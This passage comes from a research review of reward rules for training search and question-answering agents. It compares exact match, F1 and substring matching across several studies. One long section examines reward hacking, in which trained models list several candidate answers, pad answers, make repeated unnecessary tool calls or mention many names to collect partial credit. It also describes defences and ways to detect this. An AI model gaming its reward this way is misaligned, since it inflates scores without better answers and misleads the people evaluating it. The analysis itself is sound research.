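Switching from PPO to REINFORCE, an older method without a critic, also removes most of the advantage of penalised F1. Xu and colleagues' REINFORCE models scored 43.7% at 7B and 32.8% at 3B with exact match as the reward. Their final system, which combines REINFORCE with penalised F1, scored 44.2% and 33.1%. The advantage at 3B therefore falls from 2.4 points with PPO to 0.3 with REINFORCE.

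The penalty for not answering works much like the floor in the Leiden experiment, since both make a wrong answer worth 0.1 more than no answer.

### Two-way matching in LoongRL

Wang and colleagues compared four rewards for LoongRL's 7B model, which they trained from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The model receives up to about 16,000 tokens of text instead of searching, and the relevant documents are mixed in among many irrelevant ones. In the hardest training examples, the question is hidden too. The prompt gives the model a code to look up in the text, each code leads to the next, and the last one leads to the question. Scores are in percent.

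| Reward in training | Average | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way substring match | 72.4 | 83.1 | 91.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Exact match | 69.2 | 82.7 | 91.3 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 54.9 |
| Model judge | 66.9 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Token F1 | 65.1 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 58.0 | 46.6 | 55.0 |

(The paper prints an average of 65.2 for the judge, but its five scores average 66.9.)

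Training with two-way matching gives an average score 3.2 points higher than training with exact match. The whole lead comes from NarrativeQA and QASPER, whose questions are about stories and research papers. On the three multi-hop datasets that supplied the question-answering training data, exact match averages 80.1% and two-way matching 79.9%, so the looser rule didn't help the model with the kinds of questions it had trained on.

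The gain on the other two datasets may have occurred because exact match trains a model to give only a bare name. That suits HotpotQA but may be too little to answer a question about a plot or a research method. Wang and colleagues describe the test scores only as accuracy, so the gain could come from better reasoning or from answers in a form that the test happens to accept.

F1 scored 4.1 points lower than exact match overall and was ahead only on QASPER, by 0.1 points. Exact match produced the best score of the four rewards on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Song and colleagues' exact-match model did very badly. The answers in that dataset evidently aren't too varied for an exact-match reward to work.

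The choice of training questions may have helped exact match here. Wang and colleagues had a 32B model attempt 277,000 questions eight times each, and kept the 72,000 it answered correctly in some attempts but not all. This filter would tend to remove questions with a wrong or oddly worded reference answer, which are the most likely to produce false negatives in training.

### Why the results conflict

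The last column of this table is the F1 model's average score minus the exact-match model's, so a positive number means the F1 model scored higher. All the scores are exact match except Wang and colleagues', which are accuracies.

| Source | Model size | Algorithm | Rollouts per question | Penalty or bonus for format | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | 5 | None | +3.4 |
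| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | 16 | −2 for a format error | +16.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B | PPO | 1 | None | −0.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | PPO | 1 | None | −3.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | GRPO | 8 | None | −4.1 |

Model size can't explain the pattern, since the best and worst results for F1 both come from 7B models. The training algorithm alone can't explain it either, because GRPO was used in both favorable and unfavorable results for F1.

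The results fit better with how often a model earned a reward at the start of training. Fewer than 5% of the Leiden model's early rollouts were exact matches. Song and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, each of which had taken an instruction-tuned Qwen model at least ten attempts to answer correctly. In the second stage, 4,500 of the 8,148 questions had taken more than 20. If each rollout has a 5% chance of being correct, 16 rollouts will include at least one correct answer for 56% of questions. If exact match rejected half of the correct answers, only 33% of such questions would produce any reward, so partial credit is useful in that situation.

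Wang and colleagues' model was much stronger before training, scoring between 34.0% and 69.5% on the three multi-hop test sets. At 34%, about 96% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers, although the share in training was probably lower because many training questions were harder. When exact match already separates good rollouts from bad ones, F1 adds little useful information but still gives credit to wrong answers that share a word with the reference.

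Xu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Before training, their agent averaged 17.2% with the 7B model and 5.5% with the 3B model. The F1 reward did better relative to exact match with the weaker 3B model, with or without the penalties.

The substring-match result is harder to explain, because substring match also gives only two possible rewards, yet it did nearly as well as F1 on Song and colleagues' hard questions. If exact match failed because it rewarded too few answers, it must have rejected many that substring match accepted. This could have happened early in training, if the base model was still putting whole sentences between its answer tags, but the paper gives no count of such answers.

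Format penalties may explain why training with an F1 reward collapsed for Xu and colleagues but not for Song and colleagues. In Song and colleagues' study, an output without a tagged answer broke the format rules and lost 2 points, which strongly discouraged leaving out the answer. But the plain F1 runs in Leiden had no such penalty and didn't collapse either, which suggests that PPO or the prompt contributed to the collapse.

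Some of the disagreement could also be chance. The three studies of larger models each report only one run per reward. In the Leiden experiment, changing only the random seed moved average token F1 by about four points for both F1 rewards. That is more than the 2.5-point difference in average token F1 between the F1 and exact-match rewards in Xu and colleagues' 7B experiment.

Results also differ when two teams follow the same recipe. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce Jin and colleagues' Search-R1, which uses an exact-match reward, and their 7B model averaged 40.3%. Jin and colleagues report 43.1% for the same model, reward and algorithm. This 2.8-point difference is almost as large as the 3.1-point difference between F1 and exact match.

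The choice of test questions adds more uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used an F1-based reward on HotpotQA to compare a new training method with ordinary GRPO. The new method scored 1.9% higher on 500 validation questions, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.1%. They note that their error estimates reflect the choice of questions but not variation between training runs. Of the five differences in the table, only the one from R1-Searcher is clearly too large to be explained by the choice of questions, and a single failed training run could have produced it.

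### How much does the reward matter compared with other choices?

The documents available to a search agent can matter more than the details of its training. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with four methods on 9,000 multi-hop questions. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that is standard in this research lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the questions. Adding the missing documents before training raised average exact match by 2.1 to 5.8 points, depending on the method. The researchers tested all the models in that comparison with the complete collection.

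Zhao and colleagues conclude that the document collection matters more than the training method. Their results support this for two of the four methods, which gained 5.8 and 5.4 points from the added documents. Those gains are larger than the 4.9 points between the best and worst methods when all four used the complete collection.

Of the 3,321 questions with missing documents, the agent trained only on exact match answered 1,697 correctly at least once, probably from memory. An agent learns nothing from a question it always fails, but on 866 of these questions some rollouts were right and others wrong, so training rewarded lucky guesses as if they were good searches. After the researchers removed all 3,321 questions, adding the missing documents to the collection changed the scores by about one point or less. Xu and colleagues used the same 2018 collection and trained partly on HotpotQA,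 as did Jin and colleagues, so both groups' agents may have learned from guesses too.

Zhao and colleagues compared ways of rewarding the intermediate searches. They didn't compare exact match with F1, so their results give a sense of scale but no direct evidence about the answer reward. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the other studies, in points of average exact match. The test sets differ between studies, so only large differences are meaningful.

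| Change | Model | Effect (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match reward to plain F1 | 7B | −3.1 | Xu and colleagues |
| Plain F1 to F1 with penalties | 7B | +3.8 | Xu and colleagues |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning to one that doesn't | 7B | +1.9 | Xu and colleagues |
| PPO to REINFORCE | 7B | +1.5 | Xu and colleagues |
| PPO to GRPO | 7B base | −8.1 | Jin and colleagues |
| Format reward added to exact match, with PPO | 3B base | +8.6 | Jin and colleagues |
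| Keyword search to search by meaning | 7B base | +7.8 | Jin and colleagues |
| Missing documents added for training | 8B | +2.1 to +5.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Missing documents added for testing | 8B | +8.6 to +9.6 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar format for search requests to the model's usual one | 8B | −0.2 to +7.1 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Training batch of 512 questions to 32 | 8B | +1.9 to +9.4 | Zhao and colleagues |

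Training data also had a large effect in the other two studies. In R1-Searcher, with the F1 reward, the average substring score was 43.6% after training on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone, 54.6% after training on HotpotQA alone and 60.6% after training on both. In LoongRL, replacing the hidden-question examples with ordinary ones lowered average accuracy by 6.2 points, about twice the difference between exact match and two-way matching.

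These choices also affect one another, so a result from one set-up may not carry over to another. Jin and colleagues tested the format reward in 12 combinations of model size, starting model and algorithm. It raised the average score in eight and lowered it in four, with effects ranging from −2.0 to +8.6 points. For the 7B base model, it added 7.0 points with GRPO but only 0.3 with PPO. The effect of an answer reward could plausibly vary as much, but none of these studies compared exact match with F1 under more than one algorithm while keeping everything else the same.

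## How can a model exploit a lenient matching rule?

A lenient rule sometimes rewards an answer that doesn't commit to anything, and training then makes such answers more common. Under substring match, a model can earn more reward by naming several candidates, without knowing more. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls.

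### Why listing candidates pays

Suppose a model has two one-word candidate answers, the first with a 50% chance of being right and the second with a 30% chance. The table gives the average reward for each way of answering.

| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both, with a comma between them | 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Both, joined by "or" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
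| Both and a third with a 10% chance, with commas | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Under exact match, a model does best to give only its most likely candidate. Substring match doesn't penalize extra candidates, so the model does best by listing as many as the length limit allows.

Token F1 does charge for extra words. If the list has *k* one-word candidates and one of them is right, F1 is 2/(*k* + 1). Adding another candidate pays only if

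probability of the new candidate > total probability of those already listed / (*k* + 1)

Adding a second candidate answer raises the expected score if the second is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, listing both raises the score slightly. A third candidate would need a probability above 0.27 to raise it further.

Adding the word "or" turns this small gain into a loss, as the third row shows. The result also changes when the candidates share a word. If the choice is between Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley, naming the wrong one still earns an F1 of 0.5, so listing both never raises the expected score above that of naming only the likelier one.

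GRPO can also cancel the F1 gain from listing both candidates. Suppose four of five rollouts name only the first candidate and the fifth names both. If the first candidate is right, the fifth rollout has the lowest F1 in the group and an advantage of −2.0. If the second is right, only the fifth rollout gets any reward, and its advantage is +2.0. The first candidate is right 50% of the time and the second 30%, so the fifth rollout's average advantage is −0.4, and training discourages listing both even though doing so gives a higher average F1. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the average advantage would be slightly positive. Under substring match, the fifth rollout never scores below the others, and its average advantage is +0.6.

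### Short and empty answers

Two-way substring match also rewards very short answers, because it accepts an answer that appears inside the reference as well as one that contains it. The shorter the answer, the more references contain it. If the program compares characters, the answer "e" passes against "mary shelley" and many other names. Comparing whole words prevents that, but "of" would still pass against "University of Vienna".

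In the extreme case, a model could earn full reward on every question by giving an empty answer, since an empty string is a substring of any reference. To prevent this, the code has to reject empty answers after normalisation, which turns the answer "the" into an empty string. A stricter rule could require the answer to contain a minimum share of the reference's words, but any such threshold would reject some acceptable short names.

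The published results show no sign that a model exploited this loophole. A model that always gave an empty answer would have scored close to 100% under an unguarded two-way rule and close to zero under most others, and LoongRL's 7B model, trained with the two-way rule, did neither. *Beyond Math and Code* offers a more direct check. Removing the reverse condition lowered accuracy by only 0.31 points for CorVer, a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with the paper's method, compared with 1.48 points for the untrained model. If CorVer had learned to answer in fragments, its accuracy would have fallen more than the untrained model's.

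### The ZeroSearch puzzle

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained search agents with a second language model in place of a search engine. In preliminary experiments, they used a reward they call exact match. They report that the trained model often wrote excessively long answers, which improved its chance of including the right one, so they switched to token F1.

This account doesn't apply to exact match, either as the same paper defines it for testing or as Wang, Wei and colleagues define it for training search agents. Under both definitions, adding a word to a correct answer lowers its score from 1 to 0, so a model can't gain by writing more.

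The early reward may have been a substring check under another name, which would explain the long answers and fit the reason Sun, Qiao and colleagues give for them. Alternatively, the reward may have required identical strings, and the answers grew longer for an unrelated reason. Other experiments make the second explanation less likely. Song and colleagues found that their exact-match model wrote shorter responses during training, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment the exact-match model's early answers were shorter than the F1 model's.

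The paper doesn't say how it computed the early reward, and it reports no answer lengths or test scores from the early runs. It uses F1 for every model trained by reinforcement learning, including the Search-R1 baseline. Its observation is therefore weak evidence about lenient rules, and no evidence that a model can exploit a true exact-match reward by writing longer answers.

### Rewards that count only what the answer includes

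The reward is clearer in a paper from the same Alibaba laboratory. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, tried token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Like substring match, token recall ignores everything else in the answer, and the model learned to pad its answers. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(*L* / 8), 0), 4)

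Here *L* is the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference. An answer can be up to eight times as long as the reference without penalty, so the model can list eight candidates if they are all about the same length. The penalty for sixteen candidates is only 0.2, and the maximum penalty is 0.8. Wu and colleagues found that the model still listed candidates, and they got better results with a model judge as the reward. But they report their test scores as token recall, so any remaining padding would raise those scores too.

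A similar reward for tool use had a more extreme effect. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward counted how many of the necessary calls the model made and did not penalize unnecessary ones. After 100 training steps, the model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, when 3.15 were needed. It made 98% of the necessary calls, but in 97% of its attempts it reached its limit on calls without giving an answer. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this.

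### Lists of emotion words

Even a reward with a precision term can encourage long lists if it doesn't penalize some extra words. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, without limiting it to a fixed set of words. The scoring program reduces words such as "happier" and "happiness" to a base form, merges synonyms, and then groups related emotions using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions under broader ones. It compares the model's groups with those of the human labels by F1 and averages the result over five wheels.

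The model learned to write long lists of emotion words. If the label is "happy" and the model answers "happy, joyful", the two words are merged into one group, so the second doesn't lower precision. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms leave the score unchanged, while more words improve the chance of a match. The use of five emotion wheels may further encourage long lists, since two words that one wheel groups together can fall into different groups on another.

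The researchers tested three penalties that each multiply the reward by a fraction when the model gives more words than there are labels. The table shows that fraction for a six-word answer when there are three labels, followed by the scores on OV-MERD+, a test set of 532 videos.

| Multiplier for extra words | Three labels, six words | Score, one run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
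| None | 1 | 68.39 | – |
| log(labels) / log(words) | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| labels / words | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| 1 / (words − labels + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers but lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points in the single runs. The harshest penalty, in the last row, also caused what the paper calls reward degradation. Lian and colleagues prefer the other two.

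The long lists evidently contributed little to the score. An earlier model, trained on the same two datasets without reinforcement learning, scored 62.84, so about five points of the improvement remained after the penalties removed the lists. The penalties made the answers easier to read and quicker to generate, with little loss of accuracy. The paper doesn't report how long the lists were, so readers can't tell how much shorter they became.

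The logarithmic penalty can be harsher than the simple ratio. If a video has only one label, log(labels) is zero, so any answer with two or more words earns nothing unless the code handles that case separately. With two labels and three words, the multiplier is 0.63, compared with 0.67 from the simple ratio.

The model may also have continued to name too many emotions despite the penalty. The final model, trained with the logarithmic version of the penalty, scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below the earlier model on four tests of whether a speaker's attitude is positive or negative. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to name several subtle emotions when one simple label would do.

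### What the defences cost

If the grader checks only a tagged or boxed answer, the model earns no reward for names in its reasoning, but the grader also rejects correct answers outside the tags. The model can still put a list inside the tags, so this defence works best with exact match or F1.

A length limit reduces the number of guesses but still allows several. With a limit of ten words, a model can list ten one-word candidates, while a correct title of eleven words fails. *CoRe* (2026) trains a model to rewrite queries for a video search engine, and the model learned to mention several possible meanings of a query within the limit. The reward program also cut off anything beyond the limit before scoring, so an overlong rewrite received the same reward as one that stopped in time. Rejecting overlong answers would prevent this, but it would also give zero to more rollouts.

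A precision term, like the one in F1, penalises lists of guesses, but it also penalises correct answers that use full sentences or fuller names. Applying F1 to whole answers, as A²Search does, avoids penalising individual words, but it requires aliases for each correct answer and still gives the model some incentive to name two candidates.

### Penalties for outdated values

When the likely wrong answers are known in advance, a reward can penalise them directly. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) introduces a training environment for AI agents that must remember facts that change. The agent reads a series of conversations one at a time, keeps a short set of notes, and answers a question from the notes alone. Its reward is 1 if the answer conveys the current value, with an optional penalty, λ, if the answer also asserts an old value.

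Suppose the agent knows that a user has lived in both Detroit and the suburbs, and has a probability *p* of picking the current home correctly. Naming both places earns 1 − λ. Naming the likelier one earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. Naming one is better if

λ > (1 − *p*) / *p*

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model choosing between two answers scores higher on average by naming both, unless it is certain which is right. With a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, naming both is better only if the model is less than two-thirds sure of its preferred answer. With a penalty of 1, naming one answer is better whenever the model is more than 50% sure of it.

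This penalty has an effect only on questions for which the dataset lists outdated values. A simple string check could also penalise a correct explanation such as "The user moved from Detroit to the suburbs", because the explanation contains the old value, "Detroit".

Patel's reported training runs used only the reward for the current value, not the penalty. A program assigns this reward when it finds a normalised variant of the reference or, failing that, enough shared words. The description leaves unclear whether the matcher accepts a variant inside a longer answer. If it does, an answer that names both values would pass, although Patel calls the matcher ungameable.

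On 78 questions from real conversations, GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.7% under the matcher and 63% under a model judge. The matcher was stricter overall, but GPT-4.1-mini had never trained against it. Qwen2.5-3B did train against it, and its matcher score on the same questions rose from 7 correct to 13. Regrading those 13 answers by hand would show whether any passed by giving an old value along with the correct one.

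### Matching names in the reasoning

Some researchers use string matching to give partial credit for good intermediate steps, which gives models another way to get unearned reward. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, trained search agents on generated questions that came with a list of the people, places and things needed to reach the answer. A correct rollout earns 1, while a wrong one earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the listed names it mentions compared with the best rollout in its group.

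The program searches only the model's own reasoning for those names, because a name in a search result doesn't show that the model noticed it. When Zhao, Li and colleagues searched the whole transcript instead, many more wrong rollouts got high match rates. They chose string matching over a model judge because it is faster and because wordy reasoning had easily misled the judge.

This choice removes one source of unearned credit, but the model writes its own reasoning, so it could still collect part of the bonus by mentioning every name that might be relevant. *SPADER* (2026) instead looks for correct names only in the search results. The model can't add names to those, but it can earn credit for results that it then ignores.

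Two papers differ on whether wrong answers should earn this kind of credit. In the experiments by Zhao, Li and colleagues, the bonus raised a 7B agent's average accuracy on seven question sets from 61.4% to 64.2%, as graded by a model judge. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long texts, reports an average score of 59.0 when only correct answers could earn the extra credit and 57.1 when wrong answers could earn it too. Giving credit to wrong answers raised the total reward in training, but both of its parts, for correct answers and for intermediate steps, were lower. The paper concludes that the extra credit pushed the model towards listing names that resembled the right ones.

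The size of the bonus may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao, Li and colleagues got their best results with a maximum bonus of 0.3, and accuracy fell on most of their tests when they raised it to 0.5. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, a group with no correct answers gives the model nothing to learn from, which is the problem the bonus was meant to solve.

### Exploitation or ordinary verbosity?

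Language models often add unrequested background, and training can lengthen their answers just because the reward doesn't discourage length. A long answer therefore isn't necessarily an attempt to guess several times.

*SanSi* (2026) trained a model to give short answers under several versions of a reward and checked what any words beyond the reference answer contained. Under one version, the average answer grew from 2.6 words to 3.6, and the share of answers that contained the reference along with other words rose from 2.0% to 17.5%. A typical one was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for the reference "Dr. Socrates". The paper's grader accepted 95.6% of these longer answers as correct and classed only 1.2% as hedged. Hedged answers never exceeded 0.7% of all answers under any of the rewards.

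The reward was partly responsible. For answers of at least two words, it treated a version with one added word as equivalent to the shorter one, so it did not favor brevity. With another version of the reward, answers grew to 5.5 words and exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share that the grader judged correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%.

To show that a model has learned to exploit a rule, researchers would need evidence that its extra words are alternative answers and that the reward caused them. They could train two models that differ only in the reward, one with exact match and one with substring match, and count the candidate answers in each response during training. A model that is guessing should list more candidates on questions that are hard for it, whereas a wordy model should add background to easy questions too. They could also delete everything after the first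 candidate and grade the responses again. If a model's substring score has risen from 50% to 80% but its first candidate is still right only half the time, the whole gain comes from listing additional candidates.

None of the question-answering papers reports all of this. Song and colleagues noticed long, padded responses from models trained on substring match but didn't count how many contained rival answers. The 200 correct verdicts in *Injecting Falsehoods* don't provide the missing evidence either, because the models there were told to be brief and weren't trained with the matching rule.

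A single answer can be hard to judge, as an example from Zhao, Li and colleagues shows. Asked to identify a polar explorer, their agent gave the correct name, Karl Weyprecht, and then added about 50 words of garbled description, including his ship, his scientific project and his medal. The judge marked the answer correct, and substring match would do the same, but its token F1 is only about 0.09. The added words include all three names on the question's list, but they earned no bonus, because the bonus applies only to names in the reasoning of rollouts with wrong answers. The answer also isn't a hedge, since it proposes only one explorer. The agent may have carried a habit over from its reasoning, or it may have been wordy.

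## How much of a reported gain comes from the grading rule?

Training can raise a model's exact-match score by helping it get more questions right or by making it word its answers more like the references. A paper that reports only exact match before and after training therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better knowledge or better searching. How much the wording contributes depends on which rule the researchers used as the reward, which rule they used in the test, and how well they set up the untrained model for the comparison.

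### The rules behind six systems

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used exact match both to reward its search agent during training and to test it. It added no format reward because the model already followed the required format. Most later systems use one rule for training and another for testing.

| System | Source | Training reward | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Jin and colleagues | Exact match | Exact match |
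| ReSearch | Chen and colleagues | Token F1, plus a format reward | Exact match, model judge |
| R1-Searcher | Song and colleagues | Token F1, with a penalty for format errors | Exact match, substring match, token F1, model judge |
| ZeroSearch | Sun and colleagues | Token F1 | Exact match |
| MemAgent | Yu and colleagues | Identical strings, including capital letters | Substring match |
| LoongRL | Wang and colleagues | Two-way substring match | "Accuracy" |

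Exact match and token F1 both favor short answers, so training encouraged the first four systems to drop unnecessary words. A model that researchers only prompt has not had this training. If the test is exact match, part of the trained model's lead may come from having learned to answer briefly.

Comparing two trained models avoids much of this problem. One of Search-R1's baselines was trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine. Both models learn the wording of the datasets' answers, so a difference between their scores probably comes from the searching. The paper's headline comparison is with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents placed in its prompt. Search-R1's average score was 41% higher than the RAG baselines with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% higher with a 3-billion-parameter one, but part of those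 leads could come from matching the datasets' wording.

### MemAgent's two graders

MemAgent has the widest gap between its training rule and its test rule. Yu and colleagues define the training reward as 1 if the boxed answer is equivalent to any of the references. According to the notes that accompany the code, the answer must have the same capital letters as the reference and no additional characters. This is stricter than ordinary exact match because it skips normalisation. The test grader normalises both strings and then applies one-way substring match.

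One of the paper's example questions is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. With "Greenwich Village, New York City" as the reference, the two graders would score these answers as follows.

| Answer | Training grader | Test grader |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwich Village, New York City | 1 | 1 |
| Greenwich village, New York City | 0 | 1 |
| She is based in Greenwich Village, New York City | 0 | 1 |
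| Greenwich Village | 0 | 0 |

The last answer fails both because it is only part of the reference.

According to the code notes, repeating the training should give a validation score of about 50% during training and a final score of about 80%, because the grader changes from strict to lenient. On those figures, the strict grader rejects about three in eight of the answers that the lenient one accepts, even though the model was trained with the strict one. Further training may not eliminate some of those rejections, because a model has no general way to predict whether a particular reference answer begins with "the" or a capital letter.

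Yu and colleagues say they used the strict grader to prevent reward hacking and because they had inherited the code from earlier work on mathematics. The lenient test makes their comparison with untrained models fairer in one respect, since a baseline doesn't lose credit for putting the right name in a sentence. But anyone who compared MemAgent's 50% with another system's final score would underrate MemAgent by about 30 points.

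Some questions need several answers at once, such as all the "magic numbers" that a long text assigns to a particular word. For these, MemAgent gives credit in proportion:

score = required parts found in the answer / required parts

If the text contains four numbers and the model gives three of them, the model scores 0.75. It would still score 0.75 if it added ten wrong numbers, because the rule has no precision term. If the rule were applied to a list of two alternative names, a correct answer that gave one of them would score only 0.5.

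The proportional rule probably had little effect on the published results. The training questions come from question-answering datasets, where the reference answers are usually alternatives, and the number-finding tests in the paper require one value each.

### Which way the bias runs

The formula for two rival systems also works for one model before and after training. A rule's error is its score minus the true accuracy, so

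reported gain = gain in accuracy + (error after training − error before training)

Here is an invented example with 100 questions. The untrained model answers in sentences, and the trained model usually gives a bare name.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Exact match | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Substring match | 48 + 5 = 53 | 53 + 0 = 53 | 0 |

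The numbers after the plus signs count wrong answers that happen to contain the reference answer. Exact match makes the gain look six times as large as it is, because it rejects 30 of the untrained model's correct answers over wording but only five of the trained model's. Substring match shows no gain, because accidental matches add five points to the untrained model's score, whose answers are longer, and none to the trained model's.

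Exact match understates a model's improvement if training makes its answers longer. This may happen with a model trained on substring match, which can become both more accurate and wordier. Swapping exact match for substring match therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison, but a large difference between the gains measured under the two rules suggests that the form of the answers has changed.

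### Splitting a gain into correctness and wording

If exact match accepts no wrong answers, a model's score is the share of questions it gets right, *c*, multiplied by the share of those right answers that are worded like a reference, *w*. With subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after training, the gain splits into two parts:

from correctness = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2

from wording = (*w*₂ − *w*₁) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2

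The two parts add up to the whole gain. In the invented example, *c* rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and *w* from 0.40 to 0.91, so 3.3 of the 30 points come from correctness and 26.7 from wording.

In Kamalloo and colleagues' audit, InstructGPT's exact-match score rose 21.3 points, without any training, when its prompt included 64 examples. The formula attributes 1.4 of those points to correctness and 19.9 to wording.

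Jayadas and colleagues had no human grades for their Leiden models, but substring match can stand in for correctness. For the models trained on token F1, exact match rose from 9.2% to 30.5% and substring match from 14.6% to 37.0%. The share of answers containing the reference that were exact matches rose from 63% before training to 82% afterwards.

| Reward in training | Gain in exact match (points) | From containing the reference more often | From wording | Share from wording |
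|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 21.3 | 16.3 | 5.0 | 24% |
| Token F1 with floor | 21.5 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 28% |
| Exact match | 17.9 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 34% |

A change of format therefore explains less than half of the gain, whichever reward the model was trained on. Wording accounts for a larger share of the gain in models trained on exact match than in models trained on other rewards, so the gap between the rewards is smaller under exact-match testing. The models trained on F1 lead those trained on exact match by 3.4 points under exact match and by 7.0 points under substring match.

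The split depends partly on a convention. The formulas average the starting and final values, but another option is to change one factor first and then the other. For the token F1 models, the contribution of wording ranges from 2.8 to 7.2 points depending on the order.

The effect of the grading rule also depends on whether a paper reports gains in points or as multiples. The token F1 models' score rose 3.3-fold under exact match and 2.5-fold under substring match, so the strict rule makes the improvement look larger. In points, the gain is slightly larger under substring match, at 22.4 against 21.3. The percentage of answers that contained the reference without matching it exactly rose from 5.4% to 6.5%, because many more of the models' answers contained the reference. The paper's headline figure is a 3.8-fold rise in exact match for the best single run, whose substring score rose 2.7-fold.

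In Leiden, the share of matching answers with exactly the right form rose by a factor of 1.31 to 1.43, depending on the reward. A similar rise elsewhere would lift an exact-match score by 31% to 43% without any more correct answers. Search-R1's lead over RAG with the 7-billion-parameter model was 41%, so exact-match scores alone can't rule out that wording explains the lead. The comparison is rough, because the untrained Leiden model was far smaller than Search-R1's baselines, which may have given much tidier answers and so left less room for better wording.

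Substring match is also an imperfect measure of correctness. If the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy" and a model learns to write that instead of "JFK", its substring score rises even though both answers are correct. If the model stops listing two candidates and gives only the right one, the formula counts that as a change in wording, though most readers would call it a better answer.

### Answers that were missing altogether

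Both rules give zero to a rollout that ends without an answer, so comparing them can't show how much a model gained by learning to finish. That requires a third factor:

exact match = share of questions answered × share of answers that contain the reference × share of those with exactly the right wording

The third factor could account for much of the rise in Leiden. With seed 42, the model trained on token F1 gave valid answers to 89.3% of the test questions and scored 39.4% by substring match, so about 44% of its valid answers contained the reference answer. At the same rate, the untrained model would have reached its score of 14.6% by giving valid answers to only 33% of the questions.

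Jayadas and colleagues don't report how many test questions the untrained model answered, but only 25% to 28% of its rollouts gave a valid answer at the start of training. Those rollouts were on MuSiQue questions, which are harder than most of the test questions, so the share was probably higher on the test. If it was close to a third, learning to finish with a valid answer could explain nearly all of the rise in substring match.

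That would still be a useful improvement, because a search agent has to find its evidence and answer before it runs out of turns or text. The questions that only the trained model finishes are probably harder, so its searching may have improved even if its success rate on answered questions is the same. But the model would mostly have become better at answering in time, and a reader who sees only the two averages might assume it had become much better at working out answers.

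### Weak baselines

A gain also looks larger if the untrained model starts from an artificially low score. Jayadas and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing a good prompt before training. Replacing long system instructions with a minimal user message multiplied the untrained model's exact-match score by 6.6. They then tested 12 variants and picked a terse one, which multiplied the score by a further 1.7 or so.

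Together, the two changes raised the score about elevenfold without altering the model. With the original prompt, the untrained model would have scored roughly 0.8% instead of 9.2%. If training had still reached 35.2%, the best run's improvement would have been more than 40-fold instead of 3.8-fold.

Their tests of an older model show how little the size of a gain can say about the result. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 19.9% to 34.1% with Search-R1's training, a gain of 14.2 points. The 0.8-billion-parameter model gained 26.0 points and finished at 35.2%. The final scores are only 1.1 points apart, which is within the error of the researchers' reproduction, and nearly all the difference between the two gains comes from the starting scores. (The models also differed in their training data and rewards.)

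Baselines that use a search tool have their own settings. Yu and colleagues compared MemAgent with a RAG baseline that finds the passages most similar to a question and gives them to Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows average scores on HotpotQA questions asked about documents of ten lengths, from 7,000 to 3.5 million tokens.

| System | Average score (%) | MemAgent's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, 2 passages | 52.0 | 27.3 |
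| RAG, 4 passages | 65.2 | 14.1 |
| RAG, 6 passages | 71.3 | 8.0 |
| RAG, 8 passages | 75.7 | 3.5 |
| MemAgent-14B | 79.2 | – |

With the grading rule unchanged, MemAgent's lead shrinks from 27.3 points to 3.5 as the baseline gets more passages. The baseline's score was still rising at eight passages, so adding more might have reduced the lead further. At 3.5 million tokens, the longest setting, MemAgent led the eight-passage baseline by 6.3 points, or eight of the 128 questions.

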